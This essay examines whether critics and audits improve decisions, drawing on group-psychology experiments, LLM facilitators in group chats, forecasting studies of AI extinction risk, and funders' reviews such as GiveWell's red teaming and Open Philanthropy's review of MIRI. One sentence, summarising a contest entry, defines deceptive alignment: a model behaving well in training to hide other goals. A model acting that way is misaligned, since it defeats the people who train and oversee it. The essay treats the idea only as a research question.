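Having a critic seems to improve group decisions. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as evidence for this. But according to Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, that research usually compared such methods with "expert-based" approaches, which involve no conflict. An alignment team without a critic would more likely talk the plan over among themselves, so the comparison with consensus decision-making is more relevant.

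David Schweiger and William Sandberg made that comparison in several experiments. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied middle managers who were rising fast in their companies. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better decisions than consensus groups, and their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more. They also improved with practice.

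Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, looked for an explanation by comparing each group's work with its individual members' work. They assessed assumptions separately from recommendations, so this is one of the few experiments to measure something close to what a premise audit produces.

| Did the group do significantly better than... | Dialectical inquiry | Devil's advocacy | Consensus |
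|---|---|---|---|
| its average member, on recommendations? | Yes | Yes | No |
| its average member, on assumptions? | Yes | Yes | No |
| its best member, on recommendations? | Yes | Yes | No |
| its best member, on assumptions? | Yes | No advantage reported | No |

A group with a devil's advocate may therefore do no better on assumptions than its most perceptive member would have alone. That is still useful, since a team rarely knows in advance who that member is.

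Experiments have produced mixed results on whether critics should propose a rival plan. In a 1986 study by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, dialectical inquiry, in which critics do propose one, brought better assumptions to the surface than devil's advocacy, in which they only criticize. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994) reported the reverse in 25 groups, and the 1989 study of managers found no difference between the two methods. An auditor can reasonably choose whichever is easier to arrange.

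Members of groups with critics accepted the final decision less readily than members of consensus groups did, which matters if the same people have to carry it out. An audit may also feel more thorough than it is. In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, groups that used dialectical inquiry online thought they had evaluated the problem in more depth, but their decisions were no better. Supporters who say that an audit made them think hard may be right, but their saying so is weak evidence that it improved the agenda.

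### Critics who mean it

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, suspected that people respond differently to a critic who believes the criticism. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) contains Nemeth's own account of two experiments, both published in 2001. In the first, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. All of them initially favoured compensation below $150,000. The messages they saw, supposedly from one another, were prewritten. Some participants read that everyone agreed with them, while others read one person's arguments for a much higher award. This dissenter appeared either to hold the view sincerely or to be playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The arguments were the same in both cases.

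Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter had considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their original position, so the exercise had apparently helped them convince themselves that they had been right.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate works better when the group knows what the advocate really thinks. It compared a sincere dissenter with advocates whom the experimenter had asked to criticize the group's view. Some groups didn't know their advocate's own opinion, some knew that the advocate privately agreed with them, and some knew that the advocate believed the criticism. The script was the same each time, and afterwards the participants suggested as many solutions to a management problem as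 they could. Only the sincere dissenter led them to produce more and better solutions. Even the advocate who believed the criticism had no such effect.

Nemeth's explanation is that there is no real conflict in a disagreement when the objector is playing a role. You can't persuade the objector to change position, so there is little point in engaging with what they say. If this is right, people have even less reason to engage with a simulated outsider, because everyone on the team knows that somebody instructed the model to object and that the same model would defend the plan if prompted to.

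However, neither experiment measured whether people made better decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that a more creative solution isn't necessarily a better one, and the same is true of a more balanced list of thoughts. For example, a jury may waste time by considering both sides of a weak case at length.

### Why both results can be right

Schweiger's assigned critics did better than no critic, and Nemeth's did worse than a sincere one, so an assigned critic could easily fall between the two. In *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) reported that devil's advocacy made groups less inclined to seek out only information that supported their preferred option, but that genuine disagreement had a larger effect. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and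 managers, also found genuine disagreement more effective.

This can't be the whole explanation, because none of Nemeth's three advocates improved the number or quality of solutions. The procedures also differed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit of assigning a critic may come from the structure it gives the discussion. They add that reading a dissenting opinion alone differs from arguing about it in a group. Nemeth's critics typed from a script, so they could not challenge a weak answer or withdraw a bad point.

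Real disagreement and an assigned critic may also work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. They asked people how they would divide money between two options, then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, the tendency weakened in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

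This experiment is therefore not simply evidence against devil's advocacy. The assigned critic may have made it easier for members with real doubts to speak. For the automation plan, this suggests that the auditor should find out privately, before the meeting, whether anyone on the team already doubts that reviewers can recognise sound research. The simulated outsider's objections may make it easier for that person to speak up, but they will probably achieve less if nobody has doubts. Persisting with a plan after a setback is also sometimes correct.

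### Dissent that turns out to be wrong

A sincere critic can be useful even when wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile hiring problem, in which each member knows some facts about the candidates that the others don't. The facts that any one member has make a weaker candidate look best, so a group can find the best candidate only by combining its information.

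| Before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same weaker candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred the best one | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and somebody preferred the best one | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 70% longer and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 54% in groups that agreed. The advantage of having only mistaken dissenters is barely statistically significant, so the finding needs to be replicated. But it makes sense, since a group arguing about two weak candidates will also mention facts about the others. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about this research, Nemeth similarly says that a single challenge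 to a unanimous majority frees other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong.

This is a reason to tolerate critics from other disciplines who misread the agenda. A sociologist who wrongly believes that the first generation of agents will deploy its own successors could still get the team to discuss who makes that decision and under what pressure. It is much less clear that a model's misreadings would have this effect, because nobody on the team has to persuade the model.

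### A language model in the discussion

A recent experiment gives a more hopeful picture of models in groups. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three strangers use text chat to choose among three candidates for a university post. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and could summarise it, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate if everyone seemed to be agreeing too quickly. After new messages, the system scored how helpful each of these actions would be from 0 to 100 and acted only if the highest score was above 70. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings or to the identity of the best candidate.

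The share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate was 32.6% (15 of 46) without the model and 56.5% (26 of 46) with it. The share was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

The experiment doesn't show that the devil's advocacy caused this improvement, because no group received it alone. Nearly everyone also got a summary, and many got a nudge to speak. Some of the gain may instead have come from helping groups that were close to a unanimous correct vote reach one. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the model sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement and were more likely to end in a unanimous vote. Isolating the effect of the advocacy would require repeating the experiment with a separate set of groups for each of the three interventions.

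The task also differs from a premise audit. Each participant saw six facts about each candidate, four that everyone saw and two that only they saw, so the group had ten in total. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings among those ten. A facilitator that knows nothing about hiring can help by getting people to share what they have. But three supporters of the automation plan could share everything they know and still not discover that they are treating the errors in ten papers as independent, because this isn't a fact that one of them knows and hasn't shared. The hiring task also created disagreement by giving each member information that favoured a different candidate, whereas people who all share a premise have no such disagreement to work with. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether a facilitator like theirs helps when there is no decisive fact to bring out.

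Their result is more relevant to the panel of critics from other disciplines, because an accident investigator and an actuary know different things. A model that summarises the meeting and flags that the accident investigator hasn't spoken could be useful there, even if it generates no objections.

### When the junior member disagrees

People in a laboratory may also keep quiet because they depend on the people they disagree with for promotion or pay. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, imitated this in 24 groups of four Korean participants. Three played seniors and were told to prefer a safe choice. The fourth played a junior, was told to prefer a bold choice, and believed that the seniors would decide the junior's bonus.

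Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages. In the other half, GPT-4o did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. Lee and colleagues expected the channel to protect the junior, but it had the opposite effect.

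| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and reworded messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The counterarguments made the discussion more pleasant for the junior, who was no longer the only one disagreeing. They don't appear to have changed many decisions, about 80% of which went the way the seniors wanted. The task had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the seniors should have listened. An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), reports similar benefits from counterarguments in 12 groups, but it appears to share data with the later paper and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

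The seniors' interviews help explain why the private channel failed. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The objection came from a person, but the senior dismissed it because an AI delivered it. A newer model might word the objection better, but that wouldn't help with a listener who discounts anything from an AI.

This is a problem for an audit that hides who wrote each objection, because according to Nemeth's results, seeing that a particular person believes an objection is what makes people think about it. The solution is to reveal the sources after the team has sorted the objections, and then have the people who hold the surviving ones argue for them in person. If a surviving objection came only from a model, the auditor can look for someone who finds it convincing and ask them to defend it.

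### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The experiments so far lasted an hour or two and involved questions that participants had no reason to care about, whereas people who disagree about AI risk have often argued about it for years and built careers on their answers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and experts on various catastrophes estimated the risks and tried to persuade one another. The AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the superforecasters gave 0.38%, and few people changed their minds.

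Rosenberg and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration that tried to find out why. It brought together 22 people for eight weeks. The concerned participants were experts, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for cruxes, for which the organisers used the value-of-information measure. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case. A journal version of the paper followed in December 2025.

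| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

How much the groups converged depends on how one measures it. In percentage points, the gap shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. Odds give a less impressive figure. The concerned group went from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 1 to 4, while the skeptics went from about 1 to 999 to about 1 to 832. The ratio between the two fell from

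999 ÷ 3 = 333

to

832 ÷ 4 = 208

Over eight weeks, the gap between the concerned group and the skeptics narrowed by only 8% on a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling of the odds as an equal step. At the end, the concerned group still thought the odds of catastrophe were about 200 times as high as the skeptics did.

Even this movement may not have come from persuasion. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed so strongly, and people chosen for extreme answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones the next time, an effect known as regression to the mean. Nobody knows how far 22 similar people would have moved if they had simply answered twice.

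The collaboration was more successful at locating the disagreement. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, the skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The two groups were much closer on whether AI will eventually do severe damage than on whether it will destroy humanity this century. Events in the next few years were unlikely to settle the disagreement. One of the best questions the participants found would be answered by 2030, but they expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

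### Whether the outsiders forecast better

In 2025, when enough of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of superforecasters and experts. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall, and participants who had forecast more accurately were not clearly more or less worried about catastrophe than the rest. These results don't show that supporters of an alignment agenda would do well simply to adopt the superforecasters' estimates.

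Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

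The insiders' win counts for less than four separate successes, because all four questions depended on how fast AI would improve in the same three years. Anyone who expected rapid progress would have done well on all of them. The questions are correlated in much the same way as the ten papers by AI agents. Predicting that AI will improve quickly is also different from predicting that it will kill everyone. Someone could have been right about the Olympiad and still be badly wrong about whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well afterwards.

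The check undermines one common reason for ignoring the other side, because the short-term forecasts don't show that skeptical superforecasters are generally poor judges or that experts get carried away by their subject.

### Stubborn or already persuaded

People who change their minds only slightly after hearing an objection may be resisting a good argument, or they may have already taken it into account. In the second case, they are right not to change their minds further, because lowering their confidence each time someone repeats the same objection would be double counting.

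A study of a book event at Harvard seems at first to support the more charitable explanation. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the case that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched answers from 89 audience members before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and people who knew the subject well changed their estimates least.

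| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Experts who had already taken the arguments into account would produce this pattern, but so would stubborn experts. The estimates from before the talk are more informative, and they don't fit the first explanation very well. If hearing the case raises a newcomer's estimate by 12 points, and the experts had already allowed for it, they should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and the estimates people arrived with.

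The better-informed may also have heard more replies to the case, which cancelled out its effect. Newcomers who choose to attend a talk about extinction may already be unusually worried. Their change may also have been partly a reaction to the occasion that would have faded within weeks. The survey was anonymous, but people who have just listened to a persuasive speaker may still feel some pressure to agree. The sample is also small, especially for the experts, only two of whom changed their views at all, and the speaker and the moderator wrote up the results. The study is decent evidence that newcomers are easier to persuade, but it can't show whether their views changed in the right direction.

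The results of the adversarial collaboration are also hard to explain entirely by participants having already considered the arguments. That would explain why eight weeks of discussion had little effect, but not why the groups still disagreed so much. Each group knew that well-informed people who could state its case accurately still disagreed with it enormously. That knowledge alone should have moved each group's estimate a long way towards the other's, unless the group had good reason to think itself more reliable, and the accuracy check gives neither group much reason to think so. Even if participants had tried to allow for the disagreement, both groups can't have done so properly and remained this far apart unless they had very different evidence or starting assumptions.

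Different starting assumptions seem the more likely of the two, because the participants had spent eight weeks sharing their evidence. For example, one person may start by presuming that humanity survives new technologies, since it always has, and demand strong evidence before giving extinction even a 1% chance. Another may start by presuming that a more capable species displaces a less capable one. Each can fully understand the other's reasoning and still not change their mind. Presumptions like these are premises that the rest of a person's argument depends on. Holding one isn't necessarily stubborn, but the person should be able to say why it is the right place to start.

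A premise audit can distinguish resistance from prior consideration more directly than either study, because the sorting has already separated new objections from familiar ones. Supporters write down their confidence in a premise, then read the objections they had answered before the audit. Their confidence should hardly change. They then read the new objections that an outsider judged strong, and write down their confidence again. If it still doesn't change, they can't say they had already taken these objections into account, because the written record shows they hadn't. They may still have a good reply, but they should have to write it down and show it to someone who finds the objection convincing.

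## Whether audits have moved research money and priorities

People can lose confidence in a premise without changing their research plans. An audit is worthwhile only if someone acts differently because of it, for example by ending a project, funding another or running a test they would have skipped. The best record of such changes comes from charity evaluation. In alignment, a few organisations have invited criticism or new ideas and later reported what happened, but none set out to measure the effect.

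### GiveWell's account of its own red teaming

In 2023, GiveWell red teamed its research on its four top charities. This was two years before the pilot with language models, which GiveWell didn't expect to change its grants much. The red teaming involved little back-and-forth with outside experts, so it was closer to colleagues checking one another's work than to an outsider's audit.

The staff found 4 mistakes and 10 areas that needed more work. They forecast that addressing these would change which grants GiveWell made in 2024, adding $5–40 million in grants and dropping $5–40 million in others, compared with what it otherwise would have made. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, from December 2025, estimates that about $37 million was actually added and $20 million dropped, out of roughly $340 million in grants.

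Both figures fall within the forecast range, but the range is easy to hit because its top is eight times its bottom. The figures shouldn't be added together, because money GiveWell doesn't spend on one grant is available for another. By GiveWell's own estimate, then, about 11% of the year's grant money went to programmes that would not otherwise have received it.

Most of this came from one discovery. To decide where its money will save the most lives, GiveWell needs to know how many people die of each disease in each place. It had taken most of these numbers from a single source, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. After comparing them with other estimates, GiveWell concluded that the institute had greatly underestimated malaria in Chad and overestimated the burden of disease in Anambra, a state in Nigeria. GiveWell put more than $29 million into malaria programmes in Chad and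 decided not to renew a $20 million net campaign in Anambra.

The staff knew which source they used, but they had not examined whether it was accurate enough for choosing between places. Assuming that it was mattered more than the average error would suggest, because a funder that chooses the places with the highest estimated deaths will tend to pick ones where the estimate is too high.

| What GiveWell found | Its own score for progress, out of 10 | Effect on grants, by its own account |
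|---|---|---|
| It took disease figures from one source | 8 | About $34 million made and $14 million not made |
| It talked too little to outside experts | 8 | About $1 million made and $4 million not made |
| It underestimated how many children would get nets anyway | 7 | None |
| Its models made inconsistent assumptions | 8 | None |
| It had neglected other ways to get people to use effective products | 5 | Probably none, since the new work it lists had already begun |

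The scores measure how much of the planned work GiveWell did, and they are little evidence of whether the work mattered. For example, GiveWell had assumed 5–10% of children would have nets without its campaigns, and it now thinks 25–30% of children under five would use nets from other sources. This lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of the campaigns by 20–25% but didn't change any grants. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a programme can be much worse than its funder thought and still be better than the alternatives.

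The dollar figures also depend on GiveWell's guesses about what it would have done otherwise. The Anambra campaign alone cost more than the $14 million that GiveWell says it avoided by checking disease figures. GiveWell also credits outside experts with avoiding about $4 million, but its only example is a grant of about $10 million. Both gaps would make sense if GiveWell counted only part of each grant, to allow for the chance that it would have rejected the grant anyway. Nobody outside GiveWell has estimated those chances.

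Estimates depend on who makes them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has compared its way of valuing grants with GiveWell's, and the two differed by a factor of roughly three on a set of its own grants in 2025. If two evaluators can disagree that much about what a grant achieves, they could easily disagree about what caused it.

GiveWell already knew about the 10 weaker areas and had given them low priority, so these were objections it had left unanswered. The mistakes accounted for at least $35 million of the $37 million and $18 million of the $20 million. This suggests that objections move money mainly when they are new to the funder. However, GiveWell called something a mistake partly because it had led to important errors, so we would expect the mistakes to have larger consequences.

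### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy faced a harder problem in 2016, when it considered a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI worked mainly on "agent foundations", a highly theoretical agenda for designing reliable reasoners. One question was what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement that would take too long to prove.

MIRI supplied five recent results it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors review the written papers, and commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One of its staff also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The outside academics assessed only how much progress MIRI had made. The advisors and staff judged the agenda's central premise, that it would make AI safer. This division of labour was sensible, since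 few professors had thought about AI risk, but it meant the people furthest from the field never examined that premise.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The strong consensus among the advisors was that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered.

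By the funder's account, the review cost MIRI about $1 million a year in funding. MIRI (2016), however, announced the grant as its largest to date and said it would help double the research team again. MIRI had also begun a second agenda, closer to machine learning, but the verdict can't have caused this because MIRI announced the agenda in May 2016, before the grant.

The following year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives two main reasons. An outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning those probabilities, very positively. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

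Logical induction was one of the five results from 2016, but no outside academic had reviewed it, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. The larger grant therefore came after a new publication and an enthusiastic response from one reader. Neither resolved the objection that the agenda wouldn't make AI safer, and the advisors' opinions, on balance, still left Open Philanthropy skeptical. Open Philanthropy later added $2,652,500 over two years and said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

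Annual funding more than doubled even though the main objection still stood. This may have been reasonable, because Open Philanthropy thought that its own assessment could be wrong, that few other funders would support such unusual work, and that a small chance of great value was worth funding. A funder that backs many uncertain projects can accept an audit's finding about a premise and still fund the agenda. But anyone who judged the review by the change in funding would reach opposite conclusions in 2016 and 2017.

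### Two contests for critics

In 2022, organisers in the effective altruism movement offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement. They received 341 entries and gave $120,000 to 31 of them. While the contest was still open, Zvi Mowshowitz (2022) argued in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* that the contest would attract only criticism that accepted the movement's framework. Mowshowitz listed 21 assumptions that the contest seemed to take for granted, including utilitarianism and distributing money through grant applications.

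The organisers had said they wanted entries that would change their minds about something important. But the virtues they had listed included being "constructive and action-relevant", ideally by recommending a specific and realistic action. Mowshowitz thought this would discourage anyone who had honestly concluded that the movement should stop what it was doing. The judges were also all insiders.

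In reply to similar complaints, one of the organisers said that insider judges would show that the movement's main organisations took the contest seriously, and that people who knew an area well could best tell which criticisms of it were underrated. Mowshowitz partly agreed. Insiders have to be the judges if the only question is whether an entry changes their minds, but using them becomes a problem when they also award points for tone and practicality.

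Scott Alexander's *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022) took almost the opposite view. Alexander, a psychiatrist, observed that other psychiatrists will cheerfully agree that their whole field is racist, but get offended if someone asks why they prescribe one form of ketamine and not another. The ketamine question implies that they are failing their own patients, while the charge of racism blames nobody in particular and requires nothing of them. Alexander also argued that people discover a whole framework is wrong by collecting specific failures. The most important one for Newton's theory of gravity was a tiny error in its prediction of Mercury's orbit.

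In a reply that Alexander quoted on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Mowshowitz said that the psychiatrists were only performing. He argued that someone who seriously questioned psychiatry at their conference would get funny looks, and people would find a way to ignore them. Both writers therefore think that vague, sweeping criticism changes nothing, but they disagree about what happens when someone makes a precise attack on a field's foundations.

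GiveWell's results fit Alexander's view quite well. Most of the money moved because of a question about one data source, and GiveWell gave itself only 5 out of 10 for studying how its grants affect other funders and 4 out of 10 for investigating what its models leave out. But Mowshowitz would predict the same results, because GiveWell could check its disease figures without questioning its framework.

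It is hard to find anything that the 2022 contest changed. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, technicalities (2022), a judge who read 170 entries, reports finding dozens of new points, though most entries repeated old ones, some dating back to 2011. Of the two entries this judge picked out for changing their mind, one was about aesthetics and the other about how the movement promotes veganism. A reconstruction of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model won one of the top prizes, but the judges weren't sure that it should change any charity recommendation. Mowshowitz's essay won an honourable mention, and Mowshowitz later called it "largely a failed experiment" that had not changed minds.

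The contest also gave no prize to a warning about the movement's most urgent problem. One entry said that the movement relied heavily on money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and so had a conflict of interest when it praised him. FTX collapsed in November 2022, two months after the contest closed. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because the entry did not predict the collapse, and among 341 criticisms a few will look prophetic whatever happens. The number of unrewarded criticisms that had turned out to be right after three years would be better evidence.

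Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest is closer to the case that Mowshowitz and Alexander disagree about, because it invited challenges to the funder's own beliefs about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and split $225,000 among six winners. One winner argued that deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to hide other goals, is less than 1% likely by default. Another argued that interest rates would be higher if investors expected transformative AI within 30 years. If Open Philanthropy had fully accepted either argument, it would have had much less reason to spend money on AI risk.

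These prizes show that a contest can reward attacks on a main premise, but they seem to have had little effect. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) explained that the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning entries and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. When a reader asked how far the funder's views had moved, Schukraft answered that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". Another reader asked which judges had changed their minds, and about what. Mowshowitz commented that nobody could tell which points the judges had found useful, so the effort would probably go to waste.

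Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for its 2022 tournament, calling the tournament "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research in December 2022, before it launched the contest, so the contest can't explain those grants. The tournament, which had ended in October, might explain them, but so might Open Philanthropy's earlier interest in forecasting.

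### Looking for new agendas among newcomers

Adam Shimi, whose essay on epistemological vigilance listed six doubtful assumptions in alignment, also tried to get new people to start from different ones. In 2022 Shimi ran Refine, a three-month paid programme at Conjecture meant to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues for the programme on the grounds that the field needed far more approaches but mentors mostly steered newcomers towards the existing ones.

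By that standard, none of the five participants succeeded. According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), two were pursuing ideas of their own that did not differ radically from established approaches, and a third was still developing one. A fourth had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment. Being useful to participants is a different goal, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise.

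Shimi mainly blamed recruitment. Conjecture had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. The teaching may have contributed too. The participants spent much of their time discussing Shimi's ideas, including epistemological vigilance, and Shimi reported as one success that established researchers thought the participants had come to understand the alignment problem deeply. Like visiting critics, the participants may have picked up the field's premises as they learned. But five people over three months is too small a sample to show much, and radically new agendas are rare in any field.

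Few of the critics had changed research priorities, and the clearest change was Shimi's own, which came from an unwelcome result that Shimi had defined in advance. After the first group finished, Shimi decided that training people to find new agendas put off the hard question of what solving alignment requires, cancelled further groups and went back to research.

### How an audit can end up confirming the plan

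The people under audit often choose the evidence or the judges. MIRI selected its own five results, and Open Philanthropy decided which reviewers would assess which question. Both could have acted in good faith, since MIRI knew its work best and Open Philanthropy found it hard to identify anyone clearly qualified to evaluate it. But an organisation that keeps consulting reviewers will eventually find an enthusiastic one, so a single very positive review is weaker evidence if it came after many lukewarm ones.

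Rules can also filter out the objections that matter most. If an auditor asks critics of the automation plan for "constructive" suggestions, the auditor will hear how to improve the reviewing of agents' papers, but not from critics who think that no reviewing could be good enough. A comment in *Transcript of a Twitter Discussion on EA from June 2022* (2022) adds that criticism written to the judges' timetable is more likely to share the movement's basic assumptions and propose changes to details. An organiser can reduce this problem by also considering older criticism written for other reasons.

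Finally, people may treat surviving an audit as proof that they were right. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whose essay won a second prize in the 2022 contest, coined the term "EA judo" for a related habit. Effective altruists tend to answer a valid criticism by saying that it shows how to do good more effectively and so strengthens the case for effective altruism, but no criticism answered this way can count against the movement.

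Surviving an audit is good evidence only if the audit would probably have found a problem. Suppose that a supporter is 75% confident in a premise, and that the audit never condemns a true premise. If it exposes a false one 70% of the time, a premise that passes deserves a confidence of

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.30) ≈ 0.91

or 91%. If the critics are so sympathetic that they would expose a false premise only 10% of the time, the figure is

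0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.90) ≈ 0.77

or 77%. The second audit has told the supporter almost nothing, although both ended with the same clean report.

Supporters can discount a bad result just as easily. Before the 2016 review, MIRI predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If that was true, their lack of enthusiasm was no evidence against the agenda. It may well have been, since difficult work often looks unimpressive on a quick read. But supporters of any agenda could make the same prediction. To make it fairly, they should also say which reviewers could tell good work from bad, and how much time those reviewers would need.

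The judge technicalities, who read 170 entries, made a similar claim about fundamental criticism. Reading it doesn't change your mind at the time, the judge wrote, but it makes you notice things slightly more often, until after about three years you are a different person and can't remember why. A contest that influenced its readers in this way would look the same in the records as one that had no influence.

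### Criticism compared with other causes

Outside events have moved money on a similar or larger scale, with much less argument. After the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025, GiveWell made nearly $50 million in grants in direct response, about 14% of the $350 million it expected to give that year and somewhat more than the $37 million it attributes to red teaming in 2024. The cuts also led GiveWell to postpone most of its study of how its grants affect other funders, which was work that red teaming had recommended.

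The collapse of FTX ended the Future Fund, a large new source of AI safety grants. It also affected the supply of criticism, because the fund had been running a competition for arguments about AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) described its AI Worldviews Contest, which offered much smaller prizes, as the successor to that competition.

New results can also persuade a funder when objections don't, as logical induction did. They have the advantage that a funder can support a promising one without admitting an earlier mistake. But criticism and new information are hard to separate. To show that GiveWell's disease figures were unreliable, its red team needed the different figures that other organisations had published.

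GiveWell might also have discovered the problem without a red team. Its estimates for vitamin A fell substantially when it tried a newer edition of the same institute's data, which would probably have made somebody suspicious. In that case, red teaming brought the correction forward by a year or two. That is a smaller achievement than finding something nobody would otherwise have found, but it could still be very valuable, especially for the automation plan, where developers might deploy another generation of agents in that time.

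### What a proper test would record

A better test would start before the audit. For the automation plan, the developer would write down how it divides its money, staff and computing power between agents' research and other work, and what it expects to change over the next year if nobody audits the plan. An outsider who knows the field would separately forecast the same things. Without these forecasts, the developer could later credit the audit with changes it was going to make anyway.

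Whenever the developer then changed its plans, somebody would record the following on the day of the decision:

- what changed, in money or staff time
- which objection, experimental result or outside event prompted the change, with the date when the team first heard of it
- how likely the team thinks it is that it would have made the same change within a year without the audit
- whether a person outside the team, reading the same documents, agrees

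The record should include objections that the team rejected. An outsider would check after one year, and again after three, which of these objections had turned out to be right. Three years should be long enough to detect influence that appears slowly, if the team consults its notes.

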